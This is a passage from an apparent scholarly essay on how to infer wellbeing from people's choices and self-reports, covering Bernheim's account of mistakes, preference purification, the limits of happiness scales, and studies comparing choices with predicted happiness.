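Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. But if they also infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes, their reasoning is circular, because they can't identify either without already knowing the other.

Bernheim tries to avoid this circularity by defining mistakes in terms of what people understand. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would choose another available option once she understood. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, her favorite. Her choice was a mistake if she would take the apples after looking inside again, but it was correct, despite her confusion, if she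 would still take the pears.

The definition also handles American visitors to London who look left and step in front of a bus coming from the right. A bystander doesn't need a theory of their true preferences to pull them back, because they have misperceived what stepping forward will lead to and would wait if they saw the bus.

Bernheim still needs some premises about value. He assumes that people are the best judges of their own wellbeing when they understand what they are choosing, and that they choose what they think is best for themselves. The second premise excludes what Sen calls commitment.

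Under Bernheim's definition, Mara's late nights are clearly mistakes if she stays up because she underestimates how tired she will be, and would go to bed once she had an accurate forecast. But under the discounting account, she knows what sleep is worth and still stays up, so his definition doesn't count her late nights as mistakes, even though she loses 4 points a night. People who think weakness of will is a kind of mistake will find his definition too narrow. To widen it, they would need another way to tell weakness of will from a change of taste.

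### Testing for mistakes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of detecting poor choices. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's objectives and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. A person may choose worse than this planner because she misunderstands her options or fails to pick the best one. In principle, she could also have the wrong objectives, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could prove it. If someone drinks a lot of soda, researchers might show that she has forgotten or underestimated the health risks. If she knows all the risks and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further fact about soda can show that she is wrong. The same applies to the weight Mara gives to a pleasant evening.

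In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some were between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $14 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $30. About half of the sure amounts were a dollar above the gamble's average payoff and the rest a dollar below, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount about half the time. Participants who described each task as they chose took the sure amount 74 percent of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether this caution was a mistake or a preference for safety. Other tasks looked similar, but both amounts were certain and participants only had to calculate which was larger. Because these tasks had a right answer, the researchers could use them to check their tests for telling mistakes from preferences.

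In the first test, participants filled in a table of the chances and prizes for each option, to check whether they understood it. They got 11 percent of the tables for the gambles wrong. Participants took the sure amount in 75 percent of the tasks they described correctly and in 67 percent of those they didn't, so confusion did not explain their caution. But in the tasks without risk, participants had filled in the table correctly for about a quarter of their plainly wrong choices, which suggests that people can understand a task and still choose badly.

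Two broader tests lead to opposite conclusions about whether caution is a mistake. The first treats low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. Participants took the sure amount only 43 percent of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, compared with 78 percent otherwise, which suggests that the lack of caution was the mistake. The second test looks for the same caution in tasks that have a right answer and involve no risk. Caution looks like a mistake there, because participants chose the safe-looking option 64 percent of the time although it was the right answer about half the time.

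Follow-up experiments cast doubt on both. Researchers asked 600 new participants why they were not fully confident in some of their gambling decisions. Participants gave a top rating to a reason that implied a poor choice for only 22 percent of those decisions. For half, they gave a top rating to the riskiness of the option they had chosen, which can worry a person even when the bet is right. The match between the two kinds of task also seems to come largely from confusion. Participants who mistook a riskless task for a gamble chose the safe-looking option 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who recognized that there was no risk.

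Together, the experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and they give more support to using evidence of misunderstanding than to either of the broader tests. But the researchers could measure how many errors a test missed only where the right answer was obvious, because everyone prefers more money to less. Kőszegi and Rabin used the same kind of premise for the coins. A test that worked well on sums of money might still fail on Mara's evenings, where there are no agreed answers to check it against.

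### Whether there is a rational person inside

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that many economists are looking for preferences that may not exist. These economists try to reconstruct what someone would have preferred if nothing had distorted her reasoning, an approach called *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden say this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell causes errors, but do not explain how the agent inside comes to have its preferences.

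In one example, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another example, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Calling these choices inconsistent is easier than saying whether a rational worker would choose an apple or a Mars bar.

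This is a serious problem for Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to "nudge" people toward what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Someone with all of these would still have to decide how much she liked the mug. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Those offers can be ranked by price, regardless of how anyone perceives them, but there is no similar way to rank the apple and the Mars bar.

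In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions three claims he finds in the critique: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He also distinguishes his view from that of the economists being criticized. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the economists' approach, but argue that his defense still relies on an inner rational agent.

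*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defense. It distinguishes *procedural* rationality, roughly reasoning well, from *structural* rationality, roughly having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences are just a person's own attitudes made coherent, they do not require a hidden reasoner who had them all along. I think this answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't solve the problem of the mug, because a person could become coherent by raising the lower valuation or by lowering the higher one.

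*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that methods for inferring what is good for someone from her behavior differ mainly in which of two premises they use. One is that her real preferences do not depend on context, and the other is that the consumer is sovereign. Under the first premise, at most one of two conflicting valuations of the mug can be right, but under the second an analyst might respect both.

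Bernheim also rejects the idea that people already have true preferences to be found. He thinks they weigh up parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. His method can therefore leave a conflict unresolved. If someone would value a mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in another, and both frames count, then owning it is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. The method requires no inner agent, but it can't determine whether she would be better off buying the mug for $5.

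To exclude a choice as mistaken, however, Bernheim needs to know what the person would choose if she understood her options. The woman with the boxes can look inside and choose again, but someone with severe dementia may never be able to make an informed choice. For such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose reasoning is intact. The analyst must then assume that what those people would choose for themselves is also good for the person with dementia.

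## Assumptions that turn self-reports into evidence of wellbeing

A learner that cannot tell which of Mara's choices to count as evidence of her wellbeing could instead ask her how she is doing. Mara can rate an evening when the app locked itself as easily as one when she locked it, so the learner can use her ratings to compare situations she never had the chance to choose between.

A person's self-reported ratings are evidence of her wellbeing only if the question is about something that matters for it and the learner knows how she arrives at a number. To compare her with other people, or with herself last year, the learner must also assume that the same number means the same thing. To judge a month or a life from ratings of single moments, the learner needs a rule for combining them.

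### Which question to ask

Surveys may ask how happy people feel right now, how satisfied they are with their lives, or whether the things they do seem worthwhile. A nurse at the end of a hard night shift might sincerely answer 3, 7 and 9. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a draft article from 2025, traces questions about feelings to hedonism and argues that questions about life satisfaction instead let people judge their lives by their own criteria. A hedonist would therefore want the nurse's answers to the first question from throughout her week. Someone who thinks a life goes well when it meets the person's own standards would use the 7, and an objective list theorist who counts meaningful work might care most about the 9. Surveying more nurses would not show which of these views of wellbeing is right.

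People also understand the same question differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked survey respondents which parts of life, what stretch of time and which other people they had in mind when they answered. Researchers need to know this, but Benjamin and colleagues found that researchers make inconsistent assumptions about it, sometimes with the same dataset.

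A person's life satisfaction rating can depend on the stretch of time they consider. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 100 British residents, of whom 38 percent had rated their current lives, 17 percent the past few years, and 12 percent their whole lives. Older people more often rated their whole lives, and some of them said they would give a lower number for life right now because their health was getting worse or their friends were dying. Surveys in rich countries often find that life satisfaction falls until middle age and then rises. Part of that rise may not be real if older people are rating a longer period than younger people.

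### From a state to a number

Suppose two teachers agree that an essay is among the best tenth in the class. One gives it 70 because she rarely goes higher, and the other gives it 88 because he starts from 100 and takes off points for errors. Anyone who saw only the marks would think the teachers disagreed, but they differ only in what economists call their *reporting functions*, the rules by which people turn an inner state or judgment into an answer on a survey scale.

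The British interviews were meant to show how people apply this rule. For 30 to 60 minutes, people explained how they had rated their life satisfaction, what kind of life they would rate higher or lower, and what 0 and 10 meant to them. Their answers mostly made sense, and those whose lives were going better tended to give higher numbers. But *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, a newer account of the interviews, reports that many respondents never use the top of the scale. One thought that a 10 would be no fun. Another, when asked about the "best possible life", included every world in the 1,800 science fiction books in his home study.

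Fabian and colleagues came to believe that people who gave an 8 and people who gave a 10 often judged their lives similarly, since both described security, comfort and good relationships. This is the interviewers' impression and would be hard to check. If it is right, a policy that improved the lives of people who gave an 8 could leave their ratings unchanged.

Few respondents thought the steps on their scale were equal. One man said the last steps were the hardest. A woman said it wouldn't take much to move her up to a 9, but she would have to lose her job, house, husband and friends to fall to a 4. The researchers sought variety and recruited people through personal networks and word of mouth, so the interviews show what kinds of reporting function exist, not how common each is.

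### Ranking two groups by average happiness

Unequal steps between the points on a scale matter when we average people's answers. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) argues that answers in a few ordered categories can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average unless we make strong assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

A long-running American survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Suppose that happiness varies continuously, and that everyone says "not too happy" below one cutoff and "very happy" above another. We can set the cutoffs at 0 and 1, which only fixes the units. Suppose also that happiness follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each of two invented groups. Group A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so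 its happiness varies more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 27% | 37% |
| Pretty happy | 38% | 26% |
| Very happy | 34% | 37% |
| Average happiness | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average happiness after rescaling | 3.0 | 5.1 |

Group A has the higher average. But suppose we replace each person's happiness *h* with e^*h*. Anyone who was happier than someone else still is. The cutoffs move from 0 and 1 to 1 and about 2.7, so everyone gives the same answer as before. If *h* has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^*h* is exp(μ + σ²/2). This is exp(0.6 + 0.5), or about 3.0, for group A and exp(0.5 + 1.125), or about 5.1, for group B, so group B now has the higher average.

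The groups' ranking reverses because B has more people at both extremes. If we order each group from least to most happy, A's members are happier than their counterparts in B up to about the 58th percentile, and B's are happier above it. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where B does better. A much gentler stretch would also reverse the ranking, since e^(*ch*) puts B ahead for any *c* above 0.16.

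Bond and Lang prove that some rescaling of this kind always exists if the two groups have distributions of the same standard shape but different spreads. In practice, the spreads are never exactly equal. Bond and Lang compare the problem to disagreeing about whether to measure height in centimeters or in the logarithm of centimeters. We do agree on how to measure height, but the survey answers fit a happiness scale *h* and its exponential, e^*h*, equally well.

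Ranking two groups by happiness without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution requires very unusual data. Nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest category, nobody in the other group can choose the highest, and the share of "very happy" people in the happier group must be at least as large as the share of "pretty happy" people in the other. In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and none met all three conditions.

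One of the nine comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in public housing a voucher to move to an area with little poverty. Years later, those who got the offer were more likely than the control group to say that they were very happy, and less likely to say that they were not too happy. If happiness is normally distributed, its average is 0.60 among those who got the offer and 0.44 in the control group. But happiness varies more in the control group, and Bond and Lang found that moderately stretching the top of the scale makes the averages equal. They don't deny that the vouchers changed people's answers, and they consider the evidence that the program reduced depression strong. Rankings of countries can change much more. Ghana ranked as either the happiest country or the third least happy, depending on which end of the scale they stretched.

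A learner could avoid the problem by comparing medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle under any rescaling that preserves order. In the invented example, A's median is higher before and after rescaling. But the median would be the same if the least happy tenth of a group became far more miserable, so comparing medians assumes that their added misery shouldn't count.

### How unevenly people space the scale

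Bond and Lang's result has most force if all rescalings are equally credible. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, denies that they are. He points out that someone who rejects equal steps must think people space the scale in some other way, and can be asked which. He also argues that people who want to be understood have reason to treat the steps as equal, because survey answers are a form of communication, and speakers and listeners rely on each other to use words and numbers in expected ways. Plant admits that this shows only how it would be rational for people to use the scale.

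Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how people use life satisfaction scales. In April 2026, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a randomly placed slider for each number, and moved the sliders to show how far apart they had thought the numbers were when they answered.

Kaiser and Lepinteur score the result from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. On a three-point scale, a score of 0.2 would mean that one step covers 60 percent of the range and the other 40 percent. Among people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average score on the 11-point scale was 0.17. About 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. These results are compatible with the interviews, since a person whose steps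 are slightly uneven would be right to deny that they are equal.

Next, they worked out how uneven the spacing would have to be to overturn published research. They reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with 28,522 coefficients, each an estimate of how wellbeing changes with something such as income or marriage. If any order-preserving spacing is allowed, about 60 percent of the coefficients can change sign, so that something that looked good for people looks bad. If the spacing can be only about as uneven as the average in the experiment, about 25 percent can. Most of these coefficients are for background factors that the papers didn't report. Among the results that the papers discuss, almost none that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level change sign under this tighter limit.

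Respacing the scale can't reverse the sign of a factor's effect if the factor moves people in the same direction at every point on the scale. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans that Kaiser and Lepinteur use as an illustration, unemployment makes people less likely to answer above 3, above 7 and above every other number, so stretching one part of the scale can't make unemployment look beneficial. In the invented example, by contrast, B had more people than A at both the top and the bottom.

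The *size* of an effect is much less certain. If the steps are equal, the same survey implies that someone with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are as uneven as is plausible, the figure could be anywhere from about $186,000 to $312,000. A government can ignore the spacing if it only wants to know whether unemployment is bad for people, but not if it must choose between creating jobs and cutting taxes.

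These results also assume that people remember how they understood the scale, and that distances on a screen represent differences in satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also had people rate their height and weight from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the real figures. That method assumes instead that people use numbers for satisfaction as they do for height. The scores from this and two other methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.24. The agreement is good evidence against very uneven spacing, but every method assumes that one difference in satisfaction can be twice as large as another.

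People's satisfaction can also change without changing their answers. In an earlier version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) imagine a treatment that lifts a few people into a higher category but makes most people slightly worse off without changing their answers, so the average rating rises while average satisfaction falls. They found almost the same results when people could answer on a continuous scale, which suggests that this problem is rare with 11 categories, though it is a more serious worry with three.

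### Whether a 7 means the same to different people

Kaiser and Lepinteur studied the spacing of the steps on the response scale and set aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. Two people can both use equal steps and still mean different things by the same number, if one reserves 10 for a flawless life and the other gives it to any comfortable life.

If people's standards for calling themselves happy differ at random, the differences tend to cancel out in the average of a large group, but not if one group is stricter than another. Bond and Lang note that with only three answer categories, nobody can tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more, researchers can test whether two groups use the same cutoffs if they assume a family of distributions for happiness. Wherever Bond and Lang could run this test, it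 rejected the assumption that the groups report in the same way.

A researcher can try to measure differences in how people use rating scales and correct for them. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people rate the same thing differently, the gap suggests how differently they use the scale. The gaps were substantial and varied with people's demographic characteristics, so they would not average out. But to correct someone's life satisfaction rating this way, the learner must assume that the person is as strict about her own life as about the calibration questions.

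### Getting used to it, or changing the scale

A person's standards can also change over time. Fabian and colleagues interviewed a woman with severe long COVID who rated her life 7 out of 10. She could work part-time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes, and a 10 would have meant running a local half marathon. She thought she would also have said 7 or 8 in 2019, when she regularly ran half marathons and a 10 had to do with finishing her PhD.

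A learner given only the two ratings might conclude that she had adapted, meaning her satisfaction had fallen and then recovered. When the interviewer asked her, she said the two scales were "totally different" and that her life was much less satisfying than before.

Both explanations predict the same ratings. Suppose her satisfaction has a true level that nobody can see, and her rating is that level divided by the value of the best life she has in mind, times 10. In 2019 her level was 70 and the best life she had in mind was worth 100, so she answered 7. If she has adapted, her level is back at 70 and the best life is still worth 100, so she answers 7 again. If her scale has shrunk, her level may be only 35 and the best life she now has in mind worth 50, so she still answers 7. Asking her the same question every year would not show which explanation is right.

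*Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction scale data* (Fabian, 2022) distinguishes both from a third possibility, a change in the person's point of reference. Someone who starts comparing herself with people who are worse off may feel better about her life. If wellbeing depends on how she sees her life, this improvement is real, even though nothing else in her life has changed.

Asking people to rate their past lives as well as their present ones can help reveal changes in how they use the scale. If the woman rated her life 7 in 2019 but would now give that same life a 10, her scale has probably changed. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) combine both kinds of rating to study the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people in a country report being happier but average happiness doesn't rise as the country grows richer. After correcting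 for the changing scale, they find that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They use the same idea to explain why Ukrainians report about as much life satisfaction as they did before the war.

The correction works only if people remember the past accurately. Someone who is ill may remember her healthy years as better than they felt, and the learner would then mistake nostalgia for a change of scale. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, recommend asking people directly whether their satisfaction has gone up or down. They found that the answers responded more to life events, and followed changes in objective benefits more closely, than differences between yearly ratings did. This supports the method only if those benefits make people more satisfied. If people had fully adapted to a benefit, a measure that still registered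 it would be less accurate than one that didn't.

### Adding up moments

A learner might add up ratings of many moments. A hedonist has the clearest reason to do so, but the sum requires all the assumptions discussed so far, and a further one if the periods differ in length.

A life of 60 years rated at a steady 8 has a higher average than one of 80 years rated at a steady 7. To compare their totals, the learner must know the *neutral point*, the rating at which living neither adds to a person's wellbeing nor takes away from it. If the neutral point is 2, the longer life has the higher total, with 5 × 80, or 400, against 6 × 60, or 360. If it is 5, the shorter life has the higher total, 180 to 160. The totals are equal when the neutral point is 4.

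Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser, in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, explain that any policy that trades the quality of life against its length depends on the level of wellbeing at which people are indifferent between living and not living. They add that evidence about this level is critically scarce. Fabian and colleagues looked for such a level in their interviews and found no clear one.

Even with a neutral point, adding up ratings over time assumes that their order doesn't matter. A life that climbs from 4 to 8 has the same total as one that sinks from 8 to 4, yet many people would much rather have the first. Respondents to a life satisfaction question combine the years themselves, and may give recent years extra weight or forget the dull ones. The learner then relies on each respondent's unknown rule for combining them.

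### Contentment in deprivation

Suppose Elena has been poor since childhood, is often hungry and never learned to read. She rates her life 8. A lawyer in the same country, healthy and well paid but disappointed in his career, rates his life 6. A learner that prioritized people with the lowest ratings would help the lawyer first.

Elena's 8 may reflect how she uses the scale. If the best life she can imagine is one with regular meals, she may report an 8 at a level of satisfaction that the lawyer would call a 3. She may also think it rude or ungrateful to complain. Research on reporting functions can help with both problems. The learner could ask her to rate descriptions of other people's lives, or ask calibration questions, and correct her answer if she rated more generously than the lawyer. This correction would assume that she rates herself as she rates others, but the learner could look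 for evidence of that too.

Suppose the learner does all this and finds that she uses the scale the same way the lawyer does. She really is content on most days, and more satisfied with her life than he is with his. A hedonist would accept that she is doing well, however she came to feel that way. An objective list theorist would reply that she lacks health and knowledge, and has learned through hardship not to miss them. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires would ask what she would want if she had seen other ways to live.

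They all agree about what Elena feels and what her 8 means, so a better survey would not resolve their dispute. Plant separates the two issues in the same way, and defends the scales only as measures of feelings. If the learner simply uses her answer, it takes a side by treating her contentment as enough. Discounting the answer because she is poor also takes a side, since it assumes she is wrong about her own life, which she knows far better than the learner does.

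## What studies find when choices and reports disagree

A learner that has both a person's choices and her ratings can check whether they agree. If they always agreed, it would matter much less which of the two counts as evidence of wellbeing. Researchers have compared choices with ratings for job offers, medical careers, social media accounts and small sums of money. The two usually agree, but the disagreements tend to go in the same direction, so random error explains them poorly.

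### Choosing what you expect to make you less happy

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. The surveys used thirteen hypothetical decisions. One was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only 6. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

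The researchers asked about expected happiness because a gap between people's choices and how they felt later might have meant only that people are bad at predicting their feelings. Comparing choices with predictions made at the same time tests whether people choose what they expect will make them happiest.

Participants chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. Agreement varied a great deal with the decision, as some of the students' answers show. (The percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

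| First option or second option | Chose the happier option | Expected the first to be happier, chose the second | Expected the second to be happier, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
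| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The fruit scenario was a check on the method, since little but enjoyment was at stake, and people's choices nearly always matched their predictions of what would make them happier. But more than half of the students who expected to be happier following an interest chose the practical career. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favored that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

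The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own happiness predicted their choices far better than anything else, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered. These other aspects mattered most in the decisions the students had described as important. When students chose between an interest and a career, expected happiness explained 24 percent of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 percent.

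Asking the same person both questions may exaggerate the disagreement, because she may think the researchers want two different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues put the questions to separate groups, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. But a single scenario can also hide disagreement, because someone who would give up a little happiness for a lot of money seems to care only about happiness when the income offered is too low. Some of the Denver patients chose between a high income and a lasting legacy, with the income set at three different levels. At any one level, about 12 percent chose the option they expected to make them less happy, but among those whose answers shifted consistently with the income, 22 percent did so at one or more levels.

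A student might expect to be happier following her interest but choose the practical career. If her considered choices are evidence of her wellbeing, the career is better for her, and the happiness question left out something that matters, such as status or control. If her wellbeing is instead her happiness, and her prediction is right, she has chosen the worse life. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues interpret similar reversals as mistakes, in which people give too much weight to things they can count, such as salaries, and too little to how they will feel. She may also have chosen the career to support her parents, in which case her choice might be poor evidence of what is good for her.

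When the researchers asked the students whether any such reversals were mistakes, only 7 percent said yes, although 23 percent thought they would regret them. These answers support the first interpretation if people can recognize their own mistakes. But assuming they can is another bridging assumption, since it trusts what people say about their choices over what they say about their happiness. Weakness of will doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. In 28 percent of cases, what people said they would choose differed from what they would *want* themselves to choose. But the other aspects of life still helped to explain the answers when the researchers analyzed what people would want to choose instead.

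The same disagreement affects judgments about social progress. American women gained political and economic freedoms after the 1970s, but their average reported happiness fell. In a pilot survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare a world with these freedoms and one without them. Students who chose the freedoms but expected to be happier without them outnumbered those who chose to go without but expected to be happier with them. The fall in happiness gives a learner some reason to doubt that the freedoms made women better off if it treats ratings as the evidence, but is compatible with a large improvement if it relies on choices.

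### Ranking hospitals

People may choose differently when a decision is real. American medical students about to graduate rank the hospital programs where they would like to train, and a central system matches them to programs using their rankings and the hospitals'. The system is designed to make honest ranking the best strategy. Students usually deliberate for months, with plenty of advice, about a decision that will affect their careers and where they live.

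Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 of these students shortly after they submitted their rankings, before they learned the results. A marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one thing a person would give up for a little more of another. The students rated each of their top four programs from 1 to 100 on nine features, such as prestige, location and social life. They also predicted how happy they would be on a typical day in each program, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where they would place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

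Prestige had a weight of 2.5 in the students' rankings and 0.0 in their expected happiness. If two programs differ only by 20 points in prestige, the weight of 2.5 implies that the odds of a student ranking the more prestigious one higher are exp(2.5 × 0.2), or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62 percent. The weight of 0.0 implies a 50 percent probability that the student expects to be happier there. Social life had more weight in expected happiness than in the rankings.

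The life satisfaction and ladder questions gave weights closer to those in the rankings, but a large gap remained. Prestige had 1.4 times the weight of the average feature in the rankings, but at most 0.4 times the average in any of the three measures of wellbeing.

The students might have been accepting a few hard years for a happier career. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked how happy students expected to be in four periods that together covered the rest of their lives. They combined the answers using whatever weights best predicted the rankings, which a researcher without data on choices could not do. Even so, the combined measure was no better overall at reproducing the tradeoffs in the rankings than a single question about life satisfaction or the ladder. So expected later happiness doesn't explain the gap, at least if students can say how happy they expect to be decades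 from now.

If a hospital could either improve its reputation or give its trainees more free evenings, a learner that relies on careful, informed choices would put much more weight on reputation than one that relies on expected happiness. The case for relying on choices is stronger here than it was with the imaginary jobs, because the students had so much time, information and reason to be honest. But these conditions show only that the rankings are good evidence of what the students wanted. A program's appeal to a student's partner also counted for more in the rankings than in expected happiness. A student may well accept a less happy few years for her partner's sake, and then her ranking is partly evidence of what is good for someone else.

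The choice of evidence matters less when a learner only needs to know which of two programs is better. Rankings and expected wellbeing often favored the same program, which would happen if one program were better in most respects. They differed much more on how much of one feature was worth giving up for another.

### Accounts that people want to keep

The medical students were predicting their wellbeing and could have been wrong. An experiment can compare what people want with what they report after living without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Economists often value such an account at the payment a user would require to give it up. By that measure, losing the account makes the user worse off.

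But the users who deactivated reported higher wellbeing. They spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it than before.

If we go by people's ratings, the break was good for them, and it was a mistake to infer from the payment they wanted beforehand that it would make them worse off. If we rely on informed choices instead, the later valuations should count for more, because users then knew what a month without Facebook was like. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users gain from the platform. Users may still gain something, since a valuation can fall and remain positive.

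A learner could also defend the earlier valuations. A month away may have changed what the users enjoyed without correcting any mistake, much as someone who stops following a sport may lose interest in it. The valuations would fall in either case, so the learner can't tell from the fall alone which set to trust. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as part of wellbeing would say that the users lost something by knowing less about the news, even if they didn't miss it. And if the users compared their lives with other people's less often, part of the rise in their ratings could reflect a change in how they used the scale.

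A person can also be right to want to keep her account and still be worse off because the platform exists. In later experiments on social media, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that people wanted payment to quit a platform while others stayed, but would rather everyone quit. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 5 if nobody uses the platform, 3 if everyone does, and 0 if she is the only one who doesn't. She would need something worth 3 points to make up for quitting alone, although she would be 2 points better off if everyone quit.

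A learner that saw only her decision about her own account would conclude that she gains 3 points from the platform, even though that decision compares her options only while everyone else stays. Unlike in Norma's case, another choice can help here, because a researcher can ask what she would pay for everyone to leave. The learner must still assume that her answer reflects what is good for her rather than what she thinks would be good for her classmates.

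This kind of trap is unlikely to explain the Facebook results. In the invented example, leaving while others stay is the worst outcome, but people who deactivated Facebook reported higher wellbeing even though most other users kept their accounts.

### The weights hidden in a word

When choices and ratings disagree, ratings have the advantage that they can cover situations people never choose, but they can depend on which word the survey uses. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a man called Norman whose wellbeing depends only on hunger and fatigue. He is at 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers are better. Asked how happy he is overall, he says 4, which is the average if hunger counts twice as much as fatigue ((2 × 3 + 6) / 3 = 4). Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, which is the average if fatigue counts twice as much as hunger ((3 + 2 × 6) / 3 = 5).

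Norman feels the same when he gives both answers. But he associates "happiness" more with being fed and "satisfaction" more with being rested, so he weights his feelings differently depending on which word the question uses. Bernheim and colleagues call this the *Aggregation Problem*. Judging a life from many feelings requires deciding how much each one counts, and they argue that the ordinary meaning of a word is an arbitrary way to decide.

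Norman might report a single overall feeling instead of averaging several. Bernheim and colleagues find this less plausible, and point out that it would amount to giving that feeling all the weight. We would still need a reason to think that it was the right feeling and that the word led people to report it.

### Using choices to weight feelings

Choices show how people trade one thing for another, but not how well off people are when someone else decides for them. Bernheim and colleagues therefore combine choices with reported feelings. They ask people how each option would make them feel, and use people's choices to estimate how much weight they give each feeling. They then ask people how they feel when someone else decides, and apply the same weights.

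This method could distinguish Norma from Ruth, who both divide $10 equally whenever they can but report different feelings when someone hands them the whole prize. Suppose each gets 1 point of financial satisfaction per dollar. If Norma chose to keep everything, she would have 10 points of satisfaction and 10 of guilt. If her choices show that satisfaction and guilt count equally, keeping everything is worth 0 to her and an equal split is worth 5. When someone hands her the whole prize, she reports the satisfaction without the guilt, for a total of 10. In the same situation, Ruth reports a sense of unfairness that cancels out her satisfaction, for a total of 0.

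The main results come from an online experiment with 2,365 participants, who faced three kinds of task:

- In seven *dictator games*, the participant chose how to divide money with a partner, who would learn what the options had been. In the first game, she could take $2 and give her partner $0.50, or take $4 and give nothing. In the last, she could take $2 and give $2, or take $2.50 and give nothing.
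- In the *opt-out games*, which about half the participants played, she could play one of these games or leave quietly with a payment of between $3 and $5. If she left, her partner would never know that there had been anything to share.
- In the *computer task*, a computer assigned the same divisions, and the partner would learn that the participant was not responsible.

Each time, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. In the games, they also rated how they would have felt about the options they turned down. For the dictator games, the table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing an option when each feeling it brings goes from its lowest level to its highest and the others stay the same.

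| Feeling | All seven feelings included | Without happiness and overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 39 | – |
| Happiness | 31 | – |
| Financial satisfaction | 28 | 65 |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Pride | 1 | 10 |
| Unfairness | −10 | −12 |
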